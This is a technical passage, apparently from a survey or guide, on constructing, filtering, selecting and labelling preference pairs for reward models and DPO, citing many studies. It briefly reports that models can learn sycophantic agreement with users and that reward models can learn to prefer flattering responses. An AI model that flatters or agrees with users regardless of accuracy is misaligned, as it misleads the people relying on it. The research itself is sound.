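These results are all for DPO, and there is reason to doubt that they carry over to reward models. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs of mathematical solutions, varying whether the chosen and rejected solutions were correct. The model's score rose from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0 in all four combinations, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one right. A policy can evidently improve from training on pairs whose labels would teach a reward model to prefer wrong answers.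 In a comparison described in the next section, size-based pairs worked well for DPO but badly for reward models.

### Telling a model what to change

The fourth method sets the label first and then asks a model to write a response that fits it. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues at Google and Emory University, 2024) has a model write one response, then chooses whether the second should be better or worse. It shows the model the first response with a list of qualities, and the model picks a few of these and rewrites the response to improve or worsen them.

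A summary of an online post might read, "My flatmate left owing two months' rent. Can I keep her deposit?" If the model is told to make this summary worse in coverage and accuracy, it might write "My flatmate left owing one month's rent", which gets the amount wrong and drops the question. The original becomes the chosen response. A judge then compares the two, and the team discards the pair if the judge disagrees with the intended label, which happened about a quarter of the time.

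Shen and colleagues added these pairs to human comparisons and tested several reward models on held-out human labels. For the smallest Gemini model, accuracy on questions about Wikipedia passages rose from 63.7 to 68.0 percent, while adding ordinary pairs labelled by a model lowered it to 61.3. Replacing the list of qualities with a plain request for a good or bad response removed the gain. Skipping the judge's check lowered accuracy by only about half a point. Training on constructed pairs alone gave 61.3 percent accuracy, and a pilot mix with seven constructed pairs for every human one reduced accuracy.

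The size of these gains is uncertain. Most of the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests that the team measured them on only 256 pairs, giving a standard error of about three points if so. In a separate experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the gains were below half a point on both datasets tested.

Builders using this method should ask the model to improve responses as often as they ask it to worsen them. If the model only worsens responses, any sign of rewriting identifies the rejected one.

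### Checking whether the rule left a trace

A construction rule often changes more than the quality it targets, and the reward model learns whatever predicts the label. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with DPO. They took a model that normally wrote about six bold section headings per response and trained it to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. Nothing in the pairs indicated where to stop, and the trained model wrote 81 headings, turning nearly every word into one.

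Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how well a single surface feature predicts the label when one fixed model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones:

accuracy = ½ + ½ × |share of chosen responses with the feature − share of rejected responses with it|.

If 80 percent of chosen responses and 20 percent of rejected ones contain bullet points, then bullet points alone predict the label 80 percent of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help. Bullet points can also predict the label well within each subject even when the overall shares match, for example if the model that writes the chosen responses uses more of them than the other model in mathematics and fewer in coding.

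Length is the easiest feature to check. Curci and colleagues report how often the chosen response was longer:

| How the pairs were made | Chosen response longer (%) |
|---|---|
| Many models, labelled by a judge | 55.3 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 81.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 47.7 |

The OLMo pairs look harmless by this measure. Curci and colleagues then trained a simple logistic regression classifier on 11 formatting features, such as bold text and hash signs, but not length. On responses to school mathematics problems, it scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one 83 percent of the time for a set of OLMo pairs, and every time for a second pair of models.

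They also found that size-based pairs worked much worse in DPO than Geng and colleagues had reported. The original judge-labelled data raised a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average score by 4.8 points, while size-based pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. The two studies used different policies and mostly different generators, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. Drawing the responses from nine models instead of two improved the average for three of four policies, though it stayed well below the result with judge-labelled data.

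A builder can run a similar check before training the reward model:

1. Record surface features of every response, including length, headings, lists, bold text and common opening phrases.
2. For each pair, subtract one response's features from the other's, in random order, and train a logistic regression to predict which response is the chosen one. Keep all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split between training and test data.
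3. Report the accuracy separately for each subject and each construction rule. A result near 50 percent means that these features give little away.
4. If accuracy is high, balance the pairs, add generators or drop the rule, and run the check again.

Some surface features are legitimate evidence of quality, so a fair comparison is the same classifier's accuracy on pairs that people labelled.

Once trained, the reward model can also be tested on pairs where the suspected cue is missing. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes how a reward model fails this test if most of the chosen responses in its training data flattered the user. Another check is to change a response's surface features without changing its meaning and see whether the ranking flips. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) do this during training in *DynaCF* and give less weight to pairs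 whose ranking is easily disturbed.

Even so, a formatting check may miss some traces. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with the user from preference pairs on neutral subjects. The pairs tested included size-based ones.

### Where rules run out

Rules work best when one response contains a definite fault. A rule can produce a letter of condolence that names the wrong person, but it can't determine which of two kind, accurate letters is more tactful. Nor can it determine which response is funnier or more original, or whether a fuller answer is better than a clearer one. A builder can tell a model to make a letter less warm, but the label then depends on how that model interprets warmth, much as a judge's label would. As a policy improves, more of its responses will be free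 of definite faults, so a growing share of the comparisons that matter will require a person or model to read both responses and choose.

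## Filtering responses and selecting pairs to label

To avoid wasting labels, builders first remove unusable responses, then decide which of the remaining pairs to label.

### Filters on single responses

The filters that need the least compute should run first, so that slower models and people have fewer responses to process. Simple string comparisons can find empty fields and exact duplicates. *SP^2DPO* (2026) reports 11 duplicates and 101 pairs with an empty response among the 61,135 pairs in a release of UltraFeedback. In 26 of those 101 pairs, only the chosen response was empty, so the label wrongly ranks an empty response above a non-empty one.

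*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of open reward models, treats two entries as duplicates only if the conversation, the chosen response and the rejected response all match, so it misses a pair that appears in two datasets with opposite labels. Sorting the two responses alphabetically before the comparison would expose such conflicts. Looser matching can merge items that are different. *MultiHal* (2025), a test set of factual questions, merges questions whose embeddings are more than 0.99 similar, but exempts a group of questions about university rankings because many differed only in the year. An audit of this kind of filter should focus on merged items that differ in a number, a date or a "not".

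Generation software usually records whether the model finished or ran out of tokens, which is a more reliable way to identify truncated responses than looking for a missing full stop. Deleting every truncated response removes mostly long programs and reports, so it is better to generate these again with a higher token limit. Pairs can also be too long for the reward model's input. *TOUMAII* (Pötzsch, Rossgoderer et al., 2026), a preference dataset for tool calls (the structured commands with which a model operates other software), excludes such pairs instead of cutting them short. Cutting could remove the only passage in which the two responses differ. Counting the pairs in each subject before and after this filter shows which tasks are disappearing.

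Length limits can also catch repeated or garbled text. *PosIR* (2026), a multilingual test of search systems, sets a separate limit for each language and subject. It removes only unusually long texts, since these more often come from translation errors or duplication. A minimum length is riskier because it removes short but correct answers, such as "Canberra" in response to a question about Australia's capital.

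Garbled text can be useful as a rejected response. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to describe another model's internal states in words, allows collapsed outputs as rejected responses but not as chosen ones. The same rule makes sense for a reward model, because a policy sometimes produces garbled text during reinforcement learning, though a few examples are probably enough.

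A language filter should check that the response is in the language the prompt asks for, which isn't always the language the prompt is written in. Otherwise it deletes correct translations. Language detectors also make mistakes on code, lists of names and very short answers, so those should make up much of the audit sample.

Refusals need the most care. A model may use the same words to refuse a harmless request, such as how to kill a Python process, as it does to correctly refuse to help a user track a former partner's phone. A list of phrases will also flag a letter that declines a wedding invitation with "I'm sorry, but I can't attend". *PosIR* reduces such errors by using a phrase list only to flag candidates, then having a language model check the first 1,500 characters to decide whether the text is a refusal. For preference data, that model should also judge whether refusing was correct.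 Zhou and Li removed every response with a standard refusal phrase from the safety part of their benchmark, which suited a test of stylistic preferences. In training data, that rule would delete most of the examples in which refusing is correct. Some refusals of harmless prompts should also stay in the data, as rejected responses.

### Auditing what a filter removed

The audit has to include removed responses, because a sample of the kept ones can't show how many good responses were lost. One way is to shuffle 200 removed and 200 kept responses together and have a reviewer mark each as usable or not without knowing which group it came from. If the reviewer marks 10 of the removed responses as usable, the error rate among removed responses is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 9 percent. If the filter removed 40,000 responses, roughly 2,000 of them were probably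 good.

Losing 2,000 good responses is tolerable if they are spread over all subjects, but if nearly all of them are one-line factual answers, the reward model will train on few pairs in which a short answer is preferred. The 200 kept responses are used to measure the opposite error, which is keeping bad responses. For their benchmark, Zhou and Li had two language models review the items and a third settle disagreements, then inspected a random 20 percent themselves.

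### Filters on pairs

After filtering individual responses, the builder can use a model judge to score both responses in each pair, then filter pairs by their quality gap, the difference between the two scores. Hu and colleagues removed both ties and pairs with extreme gaps. Other pipelines set only a minimum gap. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* samples eight candidates per input, pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and keeps the pair only if the scores differ by more than 0.2.

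Requiring a minimum gap between the judge's scores removes pairs whose label would be close to random, but it also removes some pairs with a real difference that the judge missed. For example, two proofs might both receive a 4 although one of them divides by a quantity that could be zero. Two people can audit this filter by independently choosing the better response in 100 discarded pairs. If they agree on about half, the pairs are tied, but if they agree on 80, the filter is discarding useful comparisons.

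Automatic scores can fail in similar ways. Pötzsch and colleagues took correct tool calls from an existing dataset as the chosen responses and used attempts by small models as the rejected ones. They scored each attempt by how closely it matched the reference call, and discarded attempts that were equivalent to it. They also discarded pairs whose chosen call contained long passages of text, because they couldn't reliably tell whether two differently worded passages meant the same thing. After some further rules against repeats, 46.8 percent of 9.65 million pairs remained. In one of these, both calls request the price of Bitcoin and differ only in the currency, which is "usd" in the chosen call and "USD" in the rejected one. Only some systems would reject the capitals. Pötzsch and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain valid alternatives labelled as errors. Running a sample of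 the rejected calls would give an estimate of how many.

Filtering preference data with a language model judge can make the data worse. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data. One method removed every pair in which GPT-4o scored the rejected response above the chosen one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on the cleaned data and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The GPT-4o filter raised the average score on three datasets, including from 6.32 to 6.93 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered it from 6.51 to 5.66 on HelpSteer2. GPT-4o may have removed pairs that HelpSteer2's human annotators had labelled correctly. A majority vote of six reward models did better than GPT-4o on all four datasets.

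Indirect measures of quality are even riskier. Another of the 13 methods measured how much easier the prompt makes it for a language model to predict the chosen response, and removed pairs in which the prompt helped very little or very much. This lowered the average score on every dataset, including from 6.00 to 3.97 on Anthropic's human comparisons.

Deleting a pair often deletes its prompt too. *ROPO* (2024) gives the example of a noise filter discarding a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, because someone had labelled its responses the wrong way round. If a filter removes a whole category of prompts, the builder should sample new responses for those prompts.

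### Choosing pairs under a labelling budget

Even after filtering, there are usually far more pairs than anyone can label. Thirty responses to one prompt give 435 possible pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which a team at ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares ways of choosing one pair per prompt. The pipeline handles prompts in batches of 64 and repeats five steps:

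1. A pool of 30 open-weight models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answers every prompt in the batch.
2. An ensemble of 20 small networks predicts a reward for each response. The average is the predicted reward, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty.
3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. A model judge scores those two from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The response with the higher average becomes the chosen one.
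5. The ensemble trains on all the labels so far, and the next batch begins.

The 20 networks share one frozen language model, which turns each response into a list of numbers, so retraining them takes little compute. Their predictions tend to be similar for responses like those in the comparisons they were trained on and to differ for unfamiliar ones. A penalty keeps each network near its own random starting point, especially early on, so that they don't all converge on the same predictions.

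The selection rules use a range for each response, equal to its predicted reward plus or minus β times its uncertainty. (This β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty.) For example, if β is 1 and responses A, B and C have predicted rewards of 2.0 ± 0.2, 1.5 ± 1.0 and −1.0 ± 0.3, their ranges are 1.8 to 2.2, 0.5 to 2.5, and −1.3 to −0.7. The optimistic difference between two responses is the top of the first one's range minus the bottom of the second's, and the pessimistic difference is the bottom of the first one's range minus the top of the second's. The sigmoid function turns both differences into probabilities.

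| Pair | Predicted difference | Pessimistic to optimistic difference | Probability that the first response wins | Width of that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.5 | −0.7 to 1.7 | 0.33 to 0.85 | 0.51 |
| A over C | 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.05 |
| B over C | 2.5 | 1.2 to 3.8 | 0.77 to 0.98 | 0.21 |

InfoMax, an existing method, picks the pair with the widest range of probabilities, which here is A and B. It selects the comparison with the least certain outcome, regardless of how good the responses are.

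DeltaUCB, one of the team's two new rules, picks the pair with the largest optimistic difference, which is B and C at 3.8, even though A and C have a larger predicted difference. The rule selects for a large quality gap but favours responses whose quality the ensemble is still uncertain about.

The other new rule, double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), draws a random value from each response's range and takes the response with the highest value. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest. In this example the second response is always C, because its whole range lies below the others. The first is A three times out of four and B otherwise.

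The team also tested two older methods that look for the best response, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB. Both would pick A and B here, since C has no chance of being the best.

### What the selected pairs were good for

To compare the rules, the team used each one to build a dataset from the same set of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. On each dataset, they trained an ordinary reward model, separate from the ensemble, and a policy with DPO. The reward models and policies all started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model. The team evaluated the reward models on RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, and the policies on four tests covering school mathematics, checkable instructions, truthfulness and general chat. The table gives gains over the starting model, which scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the four tests.

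| How the pair was chosen | Average quality gap | RewardBench 2 | Mean of four tests after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.96 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Best and worst of all 30, by the judge | 3.32 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| Size-based (Qwen3 32B over 0.6B) | 1.63 | +0.100 | +0.137 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | +0.230 | +0.016 |
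| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.339 | +0.120 |

Size-based pairs, the method behind the delta learning hypothesis, produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. They also did worse than random pairs for reward modelling on three other collections of prompts. The team attributes this to a lack of diversity, since the same two Qwen models wrote every pair. This also means that authorship perfectly predicts the label, which probably harms a reward model more than a policy. A dataset that works well for DPO may therefore not suit a reward model, and a builder who needs both should test the dataset for each use.

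The advantage of size-based pairs for policies comes largely from the chat test, AlpacaEval 2, where gains were several times larger than on the other tests. Without that test, the average gain is 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for size-based pairs and 0.036 for random pairs. Size-based pairs also did worse than random pairs with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO.

The evidence for DeltaUCB in reward modelling is weaker than the +0.339 suggests. When the team repeated the selection with five random seeds, the gain averaged +0.282, close to the +0.278 from one run of random selection. The team had also used RewardBench 2 scores to tune the ensemble's settings for each active rule, whereas random selection has no ensemble to tune. Still, DeltaUCB beat random selection on all four collections of prompts, by 0.023 to 0.061, so a small real advantage seems likely. The advantage is much clearer after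 DPO, where DeltaUCB averaged +0.101 over five seeds, against +0.046 for random pairs.

For reward models, careful curation seems to matter more than the selection rule. On the Skywork preference dataset's prompts, the pairs DeltaUCB selected gave a gain of 0.262, while the dataset's original pairs, which its makers curated for reward modelling, gave 0.377.

Selection also takes computing time. Generating all the responses took about 600 GPU-hours, and running the selection loop took 32. The judge took another 600 because the team had it score all 30 responses per prompt for the experiments. In normal use it would score only two, which should take about 40 hours. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt, so generation and judging together would take roughly 80 hours. Active selection is therefore hard to justify on cost when a cheap model supplies the labels.

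Active selection makes more sense when people supply the labels. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection, which would save about 20,000 labels. Policies needed only 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs to beat those trained on 60,000 random pairs.

A smaller pool of models requires less generation and can keep most of the benefit of a larger one if it stays varied. In DPO tests of DRTS, the five largest and five smallest models together gave a gain of 0.090, compared with 0.112 for all 30. The 15 largest models alone gave only 0.017, probably because their responses were too similar in quality.

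### Are large gaps too easy?

The rules that did best on both measures chose pairs with large quality gaps, which Hu and colleagues discarded as too easy. A reasonable argument for discarding them is that a pair's gradient shrinks as p, the model's probability for the chosen response, approaches 1. At a reward difference of 3, the gradient's scaling factor is about a tenth of its value for a tie. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) both use this argument to favour pairs with small gaps.

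But p depends on the model in training, while Hu and colleagues measured the gap with GPT-4's ratings. A new reward model gives nearly every pair a p close to 0.5, even when a judge rates the two responses 5 and 1. Such pairs become easy only after the model has learned to rank them. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the two measures.

Label noise accounts for more of it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the true rewards of two responses differ by 0.2, a labeller picks the worse response 45 percent of the time. It would take about 270 independent labels for the majority to be right with 95 percent probability. At a difference of 3, a single label is wrong only 5 percent of the time.

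*Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* tests this on Anthropic's human comparisons. The researchers trained a first reward model on all the data, used it to measure the reward difference in every pair, and had GPT-4 compare 512 of the pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label less than half the time in the 20 percent of pairs with the smallest differences, and 83 percent of the time in the 20 percent with the largest.

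They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest differences and used each one to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each policy's answers to the chosen responses in the test set.

| Policy | All pairs (%) | Best random subset (%) | Best large-difference subset (%) | Share of pairs in that subset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40 |
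| Llama 2 7B | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50 |

The gains are probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers picked the best of several subset sizes after seeing the results. But they did the same for the random subsets, which still did worse. Accuracy on held-out pairs barely differed between the filtered and random subsets, so a builder who checked only accuracy would have missed the improvement. Keeping too few pairs also hurt, and keeping 50 to 60 percent worked best overall. The researchers suspect that reward models trained only on the most clear-cut pairs learn too simple a preference. When they kept the pairs with the smallest differences instead, the reward models fell below 50 percent accuracy.

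A simplified calculation shows why labels on nearly equal pairs and very unequal pairs can both be uninformative. Suppose that quality depends on one feature, such as the number of correct facts, and the reward model only has to learn how much each fact adds to the reward. The statistical information in one label is then proportional to d² × p × (1 − p), where d is the true reward difference and p = sigmoid(d). This product is 0.01 when d is 0.2, peaks at 0.44 when d is about 2.4, and falls to 0.17 when d is 5. Comparing two nearly equal responses provides little information about the feature because they hardly differ in it, while the result of a very unequal comparison is known in advance. Real reward models learn many features at once, so 2.4 isn't a target.

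DPO experiments follow a similar pattern. *Finding the Sweet Spot* sampled 200 responses per prompt and compared 21 ways of pairing high-scoring with low-scoring ones. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing responses two standard deviations above the mean with responses two below it gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2 percent on AlpacaEval 2. Using the best and worst of the 200 lowered the win rate by about three points, while pairing responses two standard deviations above the mean with responses one above it lowered the rate by more than 13. Too small a gap therefore did far more harm than too large a one. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) splits UltraFeedback by score gap and also finds that larger gaps work better in ordinary DPO, though it argues that close pairs can help with a different training method. *Olmo 3* at first found no benefit from using better models to write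 the responses, but saw improvement after building pairs with a wider gap.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) makes the best case for labelling close pairs. Zhao and Jun want to predict the winner of every pair with as few labels as possible, so they label pairs whose winner is still uncertain. In the earlier example, the range for A over B runs from −0.7 to 1.7, which includes zero, so either response could be better. B is better than C even at the pessimistic end of the range, so another label for that pair wouldn't change the prediction. Zhao and Jun prove that a method based on this idea needs close to the minimum number of labels, and in their experiments on real preference data it beat earlier selection methods.

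The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Under that assumption, errors on close pairs are random and average out as labels accumulate, but a model judge's errors on these pairs are often systematic. If the judge favours the longer of two similar answers, collecting more of its labels teaches the reward model to do the same. Careful human labellers or a verifier are therefore better suited to close pairs than a single model judge.

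Other evidence for hard pairs is difficult to interpret. *DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) improved DPO while training on only the 5 percent of pairs that its measure rated hardest for the untrained model. But it also added a term to the training loss, so the gain may not come from the choice of pairs.

Selecting for large gaps doesn't always help either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested it in online DPO, where the policy writes new responses throughout training. The method chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain, then the pairs with the largest reward difference by the policy's own estimate. It gave no consistent improvement over random pairs for models of up to 7 billion parameters, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Its main benefit was preventing some collapses in general ability, most clearly in a 2-billion-parameter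 model. All the candidates came from one policy, so there were probably fewer large gaps than among responses from 30 models of very different sizes. The policy may also have estimated the gaps poorly.

When a model judge labels the data for a first reward model, most of the evidence favours keeping pairs with large gaps and dropping the closest ones. The large-gap pairs should come from many different models, and the builder should check them for differences in length and formatting, which tend to grow with the gap. The best way to tell whether pairs are too easy is to test them on the reward model itself. If a trained reward model gives a group of pairs a p above 0.99, the builder can drop similar pairs from the next round.

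Close pairs become more important as the policy improves. In the DRTS data, the chosen responses averaged 4.75 out of 5 and the rejected ones 1.97, but a well-trained policy seldom writes a response that bad. A builder could reserve part of the human labelling budget for close pairs from the current policy, collect several labels for each, and keep the pairs on which the annotators clearly agree.

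## Labelling preferences with people and with model judges

Once a builder has selected the pairs, people or a model judge must decide which response in each is better. A labelling round usually has five steps:

1. Write a guideline and try it on a few dozen pairs, with several people labelling each one independently.
2. Show the two responses in random order, without naming the models that wrote them.
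3. Collect several independent labels per pair, each with a strength of preference.
4. Measure how well the raw labels agree.
5. Combine the labels, and drop pairs on which the labellers disagree too much.

Nvidia collected the 40,476 human comparisons in its HelpSteer3 dataset through two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The contractors supplied more than 6,400 labellers from 77 countries and regions. Labellers needed a relevant degree for scientific questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency in the language for work in languages other than English. They could search the web but not use language models.

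### What the guideline has to settle

Two responses are often better on different criteria, so the guideline has to rank the criteria. HelpSteer3 labellers put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. They weighed errors by importance rather than number. If a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship, a response that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong beats one that names England with the right date and city.

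The guideline also lists prompts to skip, such as requests for medical, legal or financial advice. Skipping them avoids unreliable labels but leaves no comparisons of that kind for training a reward model.

A reward model may learn whatever the guideline emphasises. When comparing code, HelpSteer3 labellers also considered comments and style. A reward model trained only on these code comparisons scored 65.5 percent on the code part of RM-Bench, where only correctness matters. This was lower than the 68.5 percent scored by a model trained only on the science comparisons. Wang and colleagues suspect that the labellers' attention to style explains the difference. A builder who wants both correctness and good style could use unit tests for the first and labellers for the second.

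### Comparisons, scores and ties

Labellers can compare two responses directly or score each one alone. Direct comparison makes small differences easier to see. Scoring takes less work when there are many responses, since four responses need four scores but six comparisons. But a labeller's scoring standards can drift, and a five-point scale produces many ties.

HelpSteer3 labellers rated each response, then compared the two on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), or marked both as invalid. The scale has no zero, and labellers who saw no difference were told to mark the shorter response as slightly better. This counteracts the common preference for long answers, but the label for a tied pair reflects only length. A separate option for ties would avoid this problem.

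### Combining labels and measuring agreement

Three to five people labelled each HelpSteer3 pair. The team dropped a pair if any labeller marked both responses as invalid. For each remaining pair, it kept the three labels closest to one another. It then dropped pairs whose three labels differed by more than 2, and averaged the three labels for the rest, rounding to a whole number.

| Labels | Labels kept | Result |
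|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, −3 | 2, 2, 1 | Average 1.67, rounded to 2: the second response is better |
| 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1, −1 | Average 0.33, rounded to 0: a tie, not used for training |
| 3, 1, −2 | None | Difference of 5: pair dropped |

The exclusion rule never drops a pair with five labels, because at least three of the labels favour the same response and those three can't differ by more than 2. For example, labels of −3, −3, 1, 2 and 3 would count as a clear win for the second response, even though two of the five people thought the first was much better.

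The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two labellers agree on 80 of 100 pairs and each picks the first response half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and κ is 0.6. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) reports similar values, 0.56 and 0.61, for two OpenAI judges on two datasets. High agreement doesn't prove that labels are correct, since two judges can share a bias.

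HelpSteer3 reports a kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalise each disagreement by the square of its size. The team calculated it after removing outlying labels and disputed pairs, so it is weak evidence of how well the labellers originally agreed. If three people chose among the six options at random, the same exclusion rule would drop 72 percent of their pairs and leave a kappa of about 0.8. A builder should calculate kappa on the raw labels and report it with the share of pairs dropped.

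The average HelpSteer3 label is −0.003, so the labellers showed almost no overall preference for the first or second position. Model judges often do.

### When swapping the answers changes the verdict

Suppose a user asks whether a litre of water or a litre of olive oil is heavier. Response A correctly answers water, because oil floats on it. Response B answers oil, because it is thicker. A builder has a judge compare them in both orders:

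| Order shown | Verdict | Response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | The first is better | A |
| B, then A | The first is better | B |

The two verdicts have the same wording but favour different responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a label only if both orders favour the same response, and otherwise recording a tie. Here A is clearly better, so the tie reflects the judge's failure to decide. The builder should leave the pair out of the training data rather than train the reward model to give A and B equal rewards. If such pairs are scarce or important, a person can label them.

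Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested four open judges with up to 8 billion parameters on 534 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can tell correct responses from incorrect ones. Swapping the order of the responses changed 31 to 50 percent of the verdicts. Where the verdict changed, the first one had been right only 47 to 51 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would be, compared with 60 to 69 percent for the other pairs. Repeating the judgement in the same order didn't expose the problem, since with deterministic settings it changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping changed 19 to 47.

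These were small judges, but *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25 percent of swapped pairs. The direction of the bias can also vary for a single judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, order affected the same model's choice in 329 cases, and the model favoured the second response in 83 percent of them. A correction measured on one task could therefore make judgements on another task worse, so judging every pair in both orders is safer. Randomising the order is enough to stop position from systematically helping one model, but the individual labels remain unreliable.

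Repeating each order still helps when the judge runs on a provider's servers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two such judges sometimes changed their verdicts on identical inputs, even at temperature 0. The same model won overall in all ten reruns, so this noise matters less for ranking models than for preference data, where each verdict becomes a label.

Swapping the order of the responses can't reveal a preference for length, because the longer response is longer in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting responses to a fixed length before judging, though cutting can remove what makes one response better. A builder could measure the bias by padding some responses with repetition and counting how often the judge then switches to the padded version.

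### UltraFeedback and its successors

Anthropic's Constitutional AI had already used labels from a model, and *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) then gave open-source developers a large public dataset of such labels. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from Pythia-12B to GPT-4, answered each of its 63,967 prompts. The pool included models of different sizes from the same family so that similar writing styles would appear at several levels of quality, which makes it harder for a reward model to judge quality by style.

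GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For each aspect, the prompt defined every score and showed all four responses together, so that GPT-4 would apply one standard to them. GPT-4 also had to give a reason for each score. Each response's average score over the four aspects determines its rank. A widely used version of the dataset takes the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one.

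The team also collected a single overall score for each response. Reward models trained on the averaged aspect scores, together with human data, reached 71.0 percent accuracy on four sets of human comparisons, against 69.9 percent with the overall scores. GPT-4 saw the four responses together when scoring the aspects but not when giving the overall scores, so the gain could come from scoring separate aspects or from seeing the responses together.

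To compare GPT-4 with people, three students labelled 400 pairs as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60 percent of the time, slightly more often than the students agreed with one another. But overall agreement can hide large errors on particular kinds of prompt, so a builder should measure agreement separately for each subject. On 266 of the pairs, GPT-4 and the students' majority vote gave the team's own models similar average win rates, 67.3 and 64.3 percent. GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than the students' on one of the three test sets and 15 points higher on another, so the errors largely cancelled out.

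Newer judges have replaced GPT-4. The Tülu team, for example, used GPT-4o. Other builders have replaced the fixed aspects with criteria written for each prompt.

### Judging one criterion at a time

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a judge checks one by one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that rubric scores show which parts of a response are right or wrong, which a single pairwise verdict doesn't.

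Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, used rubrics for questions about images. Leading models wrote a checklist for each question, with a reference answer and a weight from 1 to 3 for every criterion. A smaller open model then gave each response 0, 0.5 or 1 per criterion. The team ran this judge three times, took the median for each criterion, and added up the weighted scores. Suppose the question is which year on a chart had the highest sales, and by how much sales rose from the year before:

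| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names 2021 (essential) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the rise as 40 units (essential) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reads both bars correctly (additional) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shows the subtraction (additional) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 8 | 2 |

A pair qualifies only if the chosen response meets nearly all the essential criteria, the rejected one clearly fails one of them or partly fails two, and the totals differ by at least a set margin (5 in the experiments). A and B would qualify. The rules for essential criteria prevent a response with a wrong answer from being chosen for its many minor merits. Without these rules, the average score after DPO fell from 61.0 to 58.4.

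Rubrics raised the 30-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on five tests from 71.7 to 74.8 percent, close to GPT-5.4's 74.9, although accuracy fell slightly on one test. Stronger models wrote the rubrics, so part of the gain may come from those models' knowledge of the answers. In a separate DPO experiment, pairs selected with rubrics raised the policy's average on three tests from 81.1 to 82.7, while pairs selected by outcome alone lowered it to 75.8. The team didn't train a reward model on these pairs.

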